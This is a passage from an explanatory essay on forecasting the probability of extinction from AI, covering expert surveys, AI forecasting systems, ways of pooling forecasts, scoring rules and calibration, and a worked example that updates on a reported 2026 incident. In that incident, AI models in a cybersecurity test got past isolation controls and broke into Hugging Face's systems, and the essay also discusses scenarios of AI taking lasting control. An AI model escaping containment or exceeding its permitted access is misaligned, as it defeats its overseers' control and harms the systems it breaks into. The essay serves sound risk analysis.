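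The experts lowered their estimate for dangerous capabilities to 12% when they assumed that people would make practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks. Under the same assumption, they still put each of the 24 risks at 5% or more.

The experts' averages for the 18 risks imply only that the chance of at least one catastrophe is at least 21.5%. The researchers warned against combining the figures, and GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) repeats the warning. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. But one cause could trigger several catastrophes at once, and the categories overlap. For example, an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

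### Forecasts made by AI systems

AI systems have recently become good enough at forecasting to be another source of opinion. Most are ordinary language models, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides them through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one, built by the company FutureSearch, whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the US would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subsidiary AI agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7% and explained that halving the rate would require better medicine, quick approval, wide use and a reliable way to count colds.

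That explanation is a multiple-stage argument, with the weaknesses that Yudkowsky complained of. It also included the point that the task would be hard without a transformative acceleration from AI, so even a forecast about colds depended partly on expectations about AI.

Developers improve AI forecasting systems by having models from several companies investigate and debate a question, or by giving them data that other models can't easily reach. They can also test a system on past events using only information from before those events, then change its instructions and test it again. Human forecasters can't repeat a forecast this way because they can't forget the outcome. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI first won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition to forecast a wide variety of events, in September 2026.

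The best humans may still be slightly ahead. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points a question, down from 17.7 in early 2025, and the new margin is far too small to rule out luck. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says he thought AI systems were well behind a year earlier and now finds them close. He works with a company that makes such systems. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by humans, correctly points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the questions with known answers on ForecastBench, a leading test of AI forecasters, are mostly those with the shortest deadlines.

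Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which such systems forecast AI disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. It gives a less than 0.5% chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2030, and less than 5% by 2050. It also gives an 8.5% chance that a catastrophe from any cause does as much damage by 2050. These numbers are close to those of the human expert panel, but the agreement is weak confirmation because the AI systems may have reached them either by good reasoning or by reading earlier human forecasts.

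Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives several reasons why a good record on short questions might not carry over. For example, AI systems may be worse at conditional questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and researchers who work on the problem think they still trail the best humans.

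Conditional forecasts can also mislead people who want to know about causes. Suppose an AI forecaster gives extinction a higher probability if governments pass strict AI laws. The laws might increase the danger, or governments might pass them only after something had gone badly wrong. To tell these kinds of explanation apart, researchers are testing AI forecasters on a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

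Forecasters, both human and AI, have been unusually bad at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the best of them gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, that year. Astral Codex Ten lists this among their underestimates. Some experts see no flaw in the forecasters' method, because things with a 5% chance do happen and one underestimate of AI progress will affect the answers to many related questions. Others suspect that starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly, which works well elsewhere, is the wrong approach to AI. If they are right, forecasts of what would happen given rapid progress deserve more trust than overall forecasts from people who may have underestimated how likely rapid progress is. But those are conditional forecasts, which have been hard for the AI systems.

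We won't know until 2100 whether an AI's forecasts for that year were accurate. To test long-range forecasting sooner, researchers would like to train a model that knows nothing of recent decades and ask it to predict what happened in them. Until someone does, the case for trusting the 5% forecast for 2050 rests on the AI's success at questions that took months to settle.

### Combining several forecasts

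Pooling several people's forecasts requires the same choice of average as Freitas-Groff's reference classes and Froolow's survey. The ordinary average of 1%, 10% and 50%, the figures used earlier, is 20.3%. Their odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 1, and the geometric mean of these odds is about 1/9.6, a probability of 9.4%.

| Method | 1%, 10% and 50% | 0.01%, 10% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 20.3% | 20.0% |
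| Geometric mean of odds | 9.4% | 2.2% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |

The last column shows what happens if the most optimistic person lowers their estimate from 1% to 0.01%. The ordinary average barely moves, because 1% was already close to zero. The geometric mean falls by three-quarters, so one person who types 0.01% on a whim can outweigh two careful people. The median doesn't change. This protects against careless answers, but the median would also stay the same if the optimist had discovered something important.

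As with reference classes, the ordinary average is better if one forecaster is right and you can't tell which. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three are judging the same evidence and their random errors tend to multiply or divide the true odds, because it lets an error that halves the odds cancel one that doubles them.

The geometric mean has another attraction. Suppose news arrives that everyone agrees should double the odds of extinction. With the geometric mean, the three people get about 17% whether they update before or after pooling. With the ordinary average, they get 29% if they update first and 34% if they pool first. Pooling first is right for someone who thinks one of the three has the true picture, because bad news also makes it more likely that the pessimist is right.

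The choice of averaging method also changes how much deference to other people a final estimate implies. Suppose Hinton's own impression is exactly 50%, the people he consults say 5%, and he settles on 15%. He has given his own opinion 22% of the weight if we use the ordinary average, or 41% if we use the geometric mean of odds.

### Shared sources and self-selected panels

All three methods give an answer between the lowest and highest forecasts, but the right answer sometimes lies outside that range. Suppose two people both start at 4%, and each separately finds a good reason to move to 10%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If their reasons are independent, someone who learns both should multiply the starting odds by 2.7 twice, which gives about 23%. If they had both read the same article, the right answer would still be 10%. The two forecasts are the same in both cases, so anyone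 who pools them needs to know whether the reasons behind them are independent.

Forecasts about AI often share sources. The tournament's organisers gave participants a reading list with seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%. A participant who then wrote 5% may have agreed with the reasoning or just stayed near a respectable number. One participant suspected that many others had treated estimates of about 10% as the extreme view and hadn't wanted to go beyond it. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds, so the opinions of its 22 participants, though strong, weren't fully independent.

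Adding more forecasts doesn't necessarily improve a pool. In Wilson's comparison, the ten best bots almost tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points a question. The organisers used scores to pick the ten best, and nobody has a score for predicting extinction.

Panel members also choose to take part. In the tournament, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed were willing to debate extinction risks for months on top of their jobs, which is not typical of people who work on AI. Participants who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear war, so a panel that attracts generally anxious people will give higher probabilities for AI too.

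Averaging the forecasts from the adversarial collaboration makes no sense. The institute invited 11 people from each side because they disagreed, and the average would have been lower, without anyone changing their mind, if it had invited 15 sceptics and 7 concerned experts.

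## Calibration when the event cannot be checked

The accuracy of an average of several forecasts depends on the skill of the forecasters. The usual way to judge that skill is by calibration, the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events she gives a 70% probability happen, about 20% of those she gives 20% happen, and so on.

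A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 73 days a year, a forecaster who says 20% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts can't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A second forecaster says 80% on 73 days and 5% on the other 292. If it rains on about 58 of her 80% days and 15 of her 5% days, she is as well calibrated as he is and much more helpful. Psychologists call her ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones "discrimination". Someone who gives every new technology the same tiny chance of ending the world could be well calibrated over a century of inventions without telling us anything about AI in particular.

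### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule combines both abilities in one number. The most common is the Brier score:

(f − x)²

Here f is the forecast, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 70% chance that a company will release a new AI model by the end of the year scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Over a year in the rainy town, the man who always says 20% averages 0.16 and the woman averages 0.07.

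A forecaster might hope to improve her score by exaggerating. The table shows what she should expect if she really believes 70%.

| What she reports | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Whatever she believes, she gets the best expected score by reporting it honestly. If she believes p and reports f, her expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (f − p)². Her report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when f equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honesty gets the best expected score. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were just the distance between forecast and outcome, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 from an honest 70% and 0.30 from a false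 100%, so she would do best to claim certainty.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. The 70% forecast scores −ln(0.7), or 0.36, if the company releases its model and −ln(0.3), or 1.20, if it doesn't.

The two rules score forecasts of rare disasters differently. Suppose one engineer gives a dam a 1% chance of failing, another gives it 0.01%, and it fails. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. The logarithmic rule is therefore better at discouraging people from calling a small risk negligible, and it would give an infinite penalty to an engineer who had said 0%.

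### What training does

The best evidence on training comes from four forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that ran through all four. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to a control group or to a training session of less than an hour. The session covered base rates, averaging independent estimates, revising a forecast in proportion to the evidence, and common biases. Each year the forecasters could then choose which of 100 to 150 questions to answer, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date.

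The trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the control group's. If an untrained person averages 0.20, training would lower that to between 0.178 and 0.188. This gain is modest but impressive for an hour of training, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the trained group was just more talented. However, the result covers only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year, so training may help less keen people less. The Brier score also measures overall accuracy, not calibration alone.

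Practice was associated with better scores too. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) that accurate forecasters spent longer on each question and updated more often. That may be partly because people who are good at forecasting enjoy it more.

Someone who wants to forecast AI needs to know whether calibration learned on one subject carries over to another. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested this in *Training for Calibration* (1980). In their first experiment, people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and got detailed feedback after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, but nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. So a person who has learned not to be overconfident about general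 knowledge has only a little more reason to trust her 95% about AI, and would do better to practise on questions about AI.

### Practising on short AI questions

A calibration game is a good way to start, because it gives feedback within seconds. Open Philanthropy's *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes one that the grant-maker commissioned for its own staff and then released to the public. After that, the forecaster can write her own questions about AI, each with a deadline of a few weeks or months and a rule for deciding the answer. An imaginary record might begin like this:

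| Question | Forecast | Main reason | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A releases its next flagship model by 31 March | 80% | It has released one every spring | Yes | 0.04 |
| The top score on benchmark B passes 60% by 30 June | 30% | It has risen by only 5 points in six months | Yes | 0.49 |
| Parliament passes an AI safety law by 31 July | 5% | The government hasn't published a bill | No | 0.0025 |

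The reason matters because people tend to remember their forecasts as better than they were. It also shows what went wrong: in the second row, she assumed that a slow six months would continue. When she revises a forecast, she should add a new dated line and keep the old one, so she can later see whether her revisions helped.

She should include questions about laws, accidents and how businesses use AI as well as about what AI can do. Someone may be good at predicting benchmark scores but bad at predicting how governments will respond to them, and an argument about extinction usually depends on both. She should also compare her scores with those of a baseline that always forecasts no change. If her forecasts aren't more accurate than the baseline, her research isn't adding much.

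Such a record is informative only if it covers many questions. Suppose she gives 70% to ten events and only five happen. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about 15% of the time. If only 50 out of 100 happened, luck would be a very poor explanation. But AI questions tend to resolve together. One surprisingly good model could settle five benchmark questions at once, and she would learn little more from those five than from one.

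### Why a good record doesn't reach extinction

Nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction, so even a proper scoring rule would fail to reward honest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance of extinction by 2050, and will receive a Brier score only if somebody is alive to calculate it. Whenever she is scored, extinction has not happened, so the outcome x is 0 and her score is f², where f is the probability she reported. Lower Brier scores are better, so she gets the best score by reporting 0%, whatever she believes.

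Survival would also be weak evidence about whose forecast was right. Hubinger gives more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by September 2036. A forecast of exactly 10% implies a 90% chance that humanity survives, and a forecast of 1% implies a 99% chance. If we are all still here, that favours the 1% forecast by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1.

A forecaster could instead try to show that she estimates small probabilities well in general by forecasting unlikely events that people can check, but she would need a huge number of them.

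| True rate | Chance that none of 100 independent events happens | Events needed before a complete absence would be surprising |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | about 30 |
| 1% | 37% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 90% | about 3,000 |

In the last column, an absence counts as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance. If she gives 0.1% to each of 100 events and none happens, her record looks flawless, but there would be more than a one-in-three chance of the same record if the true rate were 1%. To show that the true rate is below 0.1%, she would need to forecast one event a day for over eight years without any of them happening. Many p(doom) disputes are about tenfold differences like the one between 0.1% and 1%.

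*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) raises another problem, which is that tournament organisers write clear-cut questions with measurable answers, while real problems such as extinction from AI are much messier.

### A test over 25 years

Long-range forecasts are rare, and most old ones are little help. Open Philanthropy reviewed historical forecasts covering ten years or more, and many were too vague to judge or depended on information that nobody could find any longer.

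The best exception comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected from only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters estimated how likely each of about 20 countries and groups was to test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the 25-year questions had resolved in 2022.

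Specialists in nuclear weapons forecast better than everyone else, with an average Brier score of 0.034 on these questions, compared with 0.057. They also beat a rule that always stated the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. The two groups were almost equally well calibrated, so nearly all of the specialists' advantage came from discrimination. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), gives the average 25-year forecasts for each country.

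| Country | Specialists | Others | Declared nuclear power by 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |

Specialists' forecasts of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons were almost as accurate over 25 years as over 5. Given one random case in which a country acquired them and one in which it didn't, the forecasts ranked the pair correctly about 97% of the time at 25 years and 98% at 5 years. On border changes, specialists did no better than anyone else, and accuracy fell from about 86% to 75% between the same horizons. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helps most when events have regular causes that are not too obvious. A country needs particular materials and equipment to build a bomb, but borders change for many different local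 reasons.

This is encouraging for people who think long-range forecasting is possible at all, but we can learn much less from it about p(doom). The researchers deliberately chose slow-moving subjects in which change was uncommon but not extremely rare, and they describe the period as placid. Forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and about 65% of their answers were zeros. Estimates of 0.1% and 4% would both have been rounded down to zero, so the study can't show which is more accurate, and that is roughly the gap between many sceptics and many worried people.

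The 1997 forecasters also answered a question that resembles extinction much more closely: whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists' average was 11% for the next 25 years, compared with 18% for the others. No one did, so the specialists scored better. But Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, with a combined logarithmic score for the 10- and 25-year forecasts of 3.21, compared with 2.63 for the others. The ranking therefore depends on whether a single event happened. They recommend the logarithmic rule for questions like this because it penalizes forecasters more heavily for dismissing a catastrophe that then happens.

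In their forecasts for 2097, specialists gave a 40% chance of nuclear use within 100 years and the other forecasters gave 42%. These estimates are too close for the groups' track records to help anyone choose between them.

### How forecasters have done on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament provides a more direct test. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, according to the economist Matt Clancy in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes the results. The table shows the probabilities that participants had given to what AI later achieved.

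| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were less accurate on every AI question. Yet across all the subjects in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were much too optimistic about green technology, and the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

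Individuals in both groups easily beat the general public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, so pooling helps on questions whose answers can be checked.

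The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't show that those who gave high probabilities of extinction were right. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. This is only weak evidence that no relationship exists, because few questions have resolved and some of them were about hydrogen rather than AI. Even a perfect record of forecasting benchmark results would test only the part of the argument about how capable AI will become. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration already expected very capable AI by 2100 and still thought extinction extremely unlikely.

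More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### One big miss, or the wrong method?

Forecasts outside the tournament have also been too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, discusses a series of benchmark forecasts that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised between 2021 and 2023. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved over that time, but superforecasters' stayed too low. The 5% forecast for a Millennium Problem in 2026 is the latest in what Astral Codex Ten describes as a run of annual underestimates.

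All these misses may come from one underestimate of the general pace of progress. If the four questions in the table are independent, multiplying each group's probabilities for the results gives about 0.003% for the superforecasters and 0.2% for the experts, which favours the experts by a factor of about 65. If the questions are in effect one question asked four times, the factor is only about 3. If the misses do share one cause, forecasters' future estimates are as likely to be too high as too low.

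Alternatively, starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly may be the wrong method for AI. Developers have been rapidly increasing the computing power they use, and performance has risen with it in a fairly regular way. A forecaster who relied on that pattern and ignored base rates would have made better predictions.

The climate results count against the simplest version of this explanation. If cautious habits made forecasters slow to expect change, they should have underestimated progress on hydrogen too, but they overestimated it. A single piece of bad luck is also an unlikely explanation, because forecasters missed in the same direction in 2021, 2022 and 2026 and had time in between to notice. Some of this may be selection, since people who list AI surprises rarely include the milestones that came late. On balance, the evidence favours raising forecasts of what AI will be able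 to do, though nobody knows by how much.

A careful forecaster can give each reading some weight. Suppose a superforecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will reach some milestone by next year. If the method is wrong and the odds should be three times as high, the probability is 25%. Someone who thinks the two readings are equally likely should say about 17.5%.

Correcting for capability may still change p(doom) very little. The superforecasters who assigned probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises gave 80% to the first, that the dangerous kind of AI becomes possible. If they had given it 95%, the product of their answers would have risen only from about 0.21% to 0.25%. Their main doubt was about humanity losing control, which nobody has a track record of forecasting.

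### Scoring people against one another

On its long-range questions, the 2022 tournament rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. A participant gives her own probability and also guesses the median answer of another group, earning more the closer her guess is. If she thinks the other group is skilled and honest and has seen the same evidence, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the right answer herself.

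Ezra Karger and colleagues tested the idea in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), using questions that would have clear answers. Forecasters rewarded for predicting one another's forecasts were about as accurate as those rewarded for being right. This is useful evidence that the method gets people to put effort into a question. But the questions were about the near future, where skilled forecasters have had years of feedback and can expect one another to be roughly right.

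When participants are rewarded for predicting another group's forecast of extinction, they might agree on a number for reasons other than the evidence. Someone who privately believes 30% but knows that superforecasters tend to say less than 1% should predict less than 1% if the other group is made up of superforecasters. If everybody has read that the respectable answer is 5%, they can all predict 5% and collect the reward, whether or not the evidence supports it. Predicting the other group's answer also takes some knowledge of its members, which has nothing to do with AI.

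### What practice can still supply

A record of someone's answers to short questions can reveal overconfidence. Suppose the things she calls 95% certain happen only 80% of the time. Her stated odds of 19 to 1 should have been 4 to 1, and she should be suspicious the next time she feels 95% sure of anything about AI, whether extinction or survival. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's results suggest that she shouldn't automatically apply the same correction to a new subject, but they give her no reason to ignore it.

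She can also check whether her forecasts for different periods fit together. If the risk in each period is f and stays the same, the risk over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

If the risk stays constant, a 10% risk over five years implies a 41% risk over 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues found that most people who gave 10% or more for the first five years gave lower figures for longer periods than a constant risk implies, and that the nuclear specialists came closest to the implied figures. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% a year and at 5% over the next 25 years has a similar problem, because 1% a year comes to about 22% over that period. She may have a good reason, such as expecting the danger to pass once researchers learn to make AI safe, but then she should state lower annual risks for the later years.

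Another check uses only a forecaster's revisions, so it works even for a question that never resolves. It adds up the squares of all the changes in her forecast. If she always weighs new evidence correctly, the total will on average be no more than p(1 − p), where p is her first forecast. This is because she can't expect her forecast to move in a particular direction. If she could, she should have moved it already.

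For a forecast that starts at 5%, the limit is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. Each full swing between 1% and 10%, the range over which Carlsmith's estimate moved with his mood, adds 0.09², or 0.0081, so six swings would exceed the lifetime limit. A forecaster can go over the limit because of bad luck or an unusual amount of news, but if it happens repeatedly, she is probably overreacting and should make smaller changes. The check can't detect an estimate that is consistently wrong. Someone who says 5% every day for life passes, even if 5% is far too low or far too high.

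## One forecast worked from start to finish

Marta is an invented school librarian, and all her probabilities are illustrative. She starts with "I am worried about AI" and turns it into a question with a condition, a deadline and a complete set of answers. If someone builds advanced AI before 2100, will there have been extinction, a lasting catastrophe, a mixed outcome or a good outcome by the end of 2100?

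### Building the tree

She could guess the four probabilities directly, but her answers depend heavily on whether AI ends up in charge. So she first asks how likely AI is to take lasting control, meaning that AI systems make the world's most important decisions for decades, though not necessarily permanently. She puts this at 30% from her own reading of the arguments, then lowers it to 20% because several people whose judgement she trusts think it much less likely. She splits the forecast only on this question, since small errors build up in a long chain of steps.

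She then imagines each branch in turn and divides 100% among the four classes.

| Outcome by 2100 | If AI takes lasting control (20%) | If it doesn't (80%) | Total, if someone builds advanced AI | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 40% | 2% | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Lasting catastrophe | 50% | 8% | 16.4% | 13.9% |
| Mixed outcome | 0% | 35% | 28% | 23.8% |
| Good outcome | 10% | 55% | 46% | 39.1% |
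| No advanced AI by 2100 | | | | 15% |

The total for extinction is 0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 2% = 8% + 1.6% = 9.6%, and the other totals work the same way. Extinction gets 2% even if AI never takes control, because people could use AI to make a disease that kills everyone. The 8% for lasting catastrophe is mostly for the possibility that dictators use AI to make themselves impossible to remove.

The last column allows for a 15% chance that nobody builds advanced AI by 2100. Marta multiplies each total by 0.85 and gives the remaining 15% its own row. She should say 9.6% if a friend asks how dangerous advanced AI would be if it is built, and 8.2% if he asks how likely it is to kill everyone this century.

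### Testing the numbers

The 0% looks suspicious. It means that AI could never take lasting control and leave a mixed outcome, and no later evidence could raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Marta thinks of a counterexample in which AI takes the rest of the universe and people securely keep the solar system. She changes the 0% to 2% and lowers the 50% beside it to 48%. The totals become 16.0% for lasting catastrophe and 28.4% for mixed, which round to the same whole numbers as before.

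She also writes down the scenario behind each figure. Her 10% for a good outcome under AI control covers systems that govern well for decades and that people could still dismiss. If she had pictured a kind ruler that nobody could remove, the whole 10% would count as lasting catastrophe, raising that figure from 16% to 18%.

In these stories, AI taking control accounts for 8 of the 9.6 points for extinction (83%), but only 60% of lasting catastrophe. The other 40% comes from people misusing AI that never takes control. If this surprises Marta, who has mostly worried about takeover, she should reconsider the 8%.

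Next she reverses the question. Without looking at the table, she estimates the chance that humanity avoids both extinction and lasting catastrophe at 65%. The table gives 74%. The figures differ because she had counted as a failure any war that killed hundreds of millions of people, even if civilisation recovered. Those futures belong in the mixed class, so she keeps the 74%. If she hadn't found a reason for the gap, she would have had to change at least one of the two figures.

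She should also check her extinction figure against a base rate. Moving from 4%, the highest of Freitas-Groff's averages, to her 9.6% multiplies the odds by about 2.5. To justify that increase, she needs an argument specific to AI, though not overwhelming evidence.

Finally, she varies the figures she trusts least, one at a time.

| Figure she varies | Low value | Extinction | High value | Extinction |
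|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes lasting control | 10% | 5.8% | 40% | 17.2% |
| Extinction if it does | 20% | 5.6% | 80% | 17.6% |
| Extinction if it doesn't | 0.5% | 8.4% | 5% | 12.0% |

Her uncertainty about how deadly a takeover would be matters as much as her uncertainty about whether one will happen, though people argue much more about the latter. If both probabilities are at their low values, the chance of extinction is 3.8%, and if both are at their high values, it is 33.2%. Both could easily be high together, since an AI able to overcome more resistance is probably also better able to kill everyone. Her view is roughly that the chance of extinction is about 10%, but she could defend anything from 4% to 33%.

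### Bayes' rule and a real event

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation got past controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marta wants to know how much this should change her 20% estimate.

She imagines 100 possible histories, and AI eventually takes lasting control in 20 of them. Suppose she thinks something like this break-in would have happened by now in 60% of those 20 histories and in 40% of the other 80. Then there has been a break-in in 12 of the histories where AI takes control and in 32 of the others. Since the break-in has happened, she must be in one of these 44 histories, so her probability of AI control is 12/44, or about 27.3%.

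Bayes' rule does the same calculation with odds:

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false, here 60%/40%, or 1.5. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4 in favour. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 1.5 to 4, which is a probability of 1.5/5.5, or 27.3% again. The probability of extinction rises from 9.6% to 0.273 × 40% + 0.727 × 2%, or 12.4%.

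Only the ratio between the two probabilities matters. If Marta had thought the break-in extremely surprising, with a 6% chance in histories that lead to AI control and 4% in the rest, she would still have ended up at 27.3%. A very surprising event can justify only a small revision if it would have been about equally surprising in both kinds of history.

The rule also applies if nothing happens. If there had been no break-in, she would have been left with 8 histories out of 56, or 14.3%. Anyone who would become more worried after a break-in has to become at least slightly less worried without one.

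### Why people disagree about the ratio

People disagree partly because some expected an incident like this more than others did. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". The blog's author, Scott Alexander, finds it hard to understand anyone who changed their mind, since he thinks people who had read about AI risk should have expected something like this. If he would have given the break-in a 95% chance whether or not AI eventually takes control, his ratio is 1 and he shouldn't change his forecast.

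Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected a much smaller incident, and she calls what she found a major warning shot. Her reaction shows that someone who expects agents to misbehave can still learn from how they do it.

Other people disagree about what the event was evidence of. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists mitigating factors: the test was about hacking, OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards, and it may have set up the test environment badly. These factors make a break-in more likely even if AI never takes control, which brings the ratio closer to 1. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, similarly treats the result as a kind of upper bound, because safeguards in ordinary use might have prevented it.

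Alexander replies that the agents pursued success at a task in a way nobody intended, which is how people worried about misalignment had always said things would go wrong. But Buck Shlegeris of the safety organisation Redwood Research warned those people against claiming too much. He suspected that OpenAI hadn't given some of the models any alignment training, in which case the break-in couldn't show that such training fails. He was guessing, but if he was right, the ratio would change.

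People who agree on the facts can still disagree about how the break-in bears on whether AI would gain lasting control. The superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions mostly doubted that damage by AI would become uncontrollable. The break-in does little to reduce that doubt, because the agents took what they needed from Hugging Face and went back to their test without trying to keep control of anything. Someone who thinks takeover depends mainly on whether AI develops unintended goals should use a higher ratio.

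Some readings of the case were reassuring. KSAT's *AI models' breakout from human control brings a told-you-so moment* (2026) quotes the computer scientist John Thickstun, who points out that the skills that let AI attack computer systems also help people defend them. Stratechery's *Hugging Face* calls the lessons "more encouraging than people realize". Alexander rejects a reassurance from the economist Tyler Cowen, likening it to a patient with early cancer taking comfort from having only a mild cough. If AI keeps getting more capable, we can infer little about later cases from the limited harm in this one.

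What people did after the break-in is separate evidence. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Alexander says this raised Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of humanity's chance of survival by a few percentage points. If Marta gave the letter a ratio of 0.8, her 27.3% would fall to 23.1%. Someone could therefore find the break-in alarming and still end the summer only slightly more worried than before. Marta doubts that the letter will lead to much, so she leaves it out.

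Her revision of about 7 points is already large for one event. Astral Codex Ten's *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* gives the example of someone who thinks it equally likely that laboratory leaks cause a pandemic in 33% of decades or in 10%. Proof that COVID-19 came from a laboratory would raise their forecast for the next decade from about 21% to only 27.5%. The essay allows for bigger revisions when an event had seemed nearly impossible or when it reveals a flaw in how someone understood the world.

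Most evidence is less dramatic. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* calculates that a probability starting at 50% and moving one point at a time would take about 2,500 steps to reach 0% or 100%. From Marta's 20%, it would take about 1,600. Both figures follow from the limit on squared changes described earlier, under which her one revision uses up as much movement as 53 of those steps. If she revises only after front-page news, she is probably ignoring a lot of smaller evidence, including quiet periods. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* shows how little quiet periods should count. If one theory gives a 2% chance of disaster on each of three occasions and another gives none, and both start out equally likely, three safe occasions lower the first theory's probability only from 50% to 48.5%.

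### One incident, many reports

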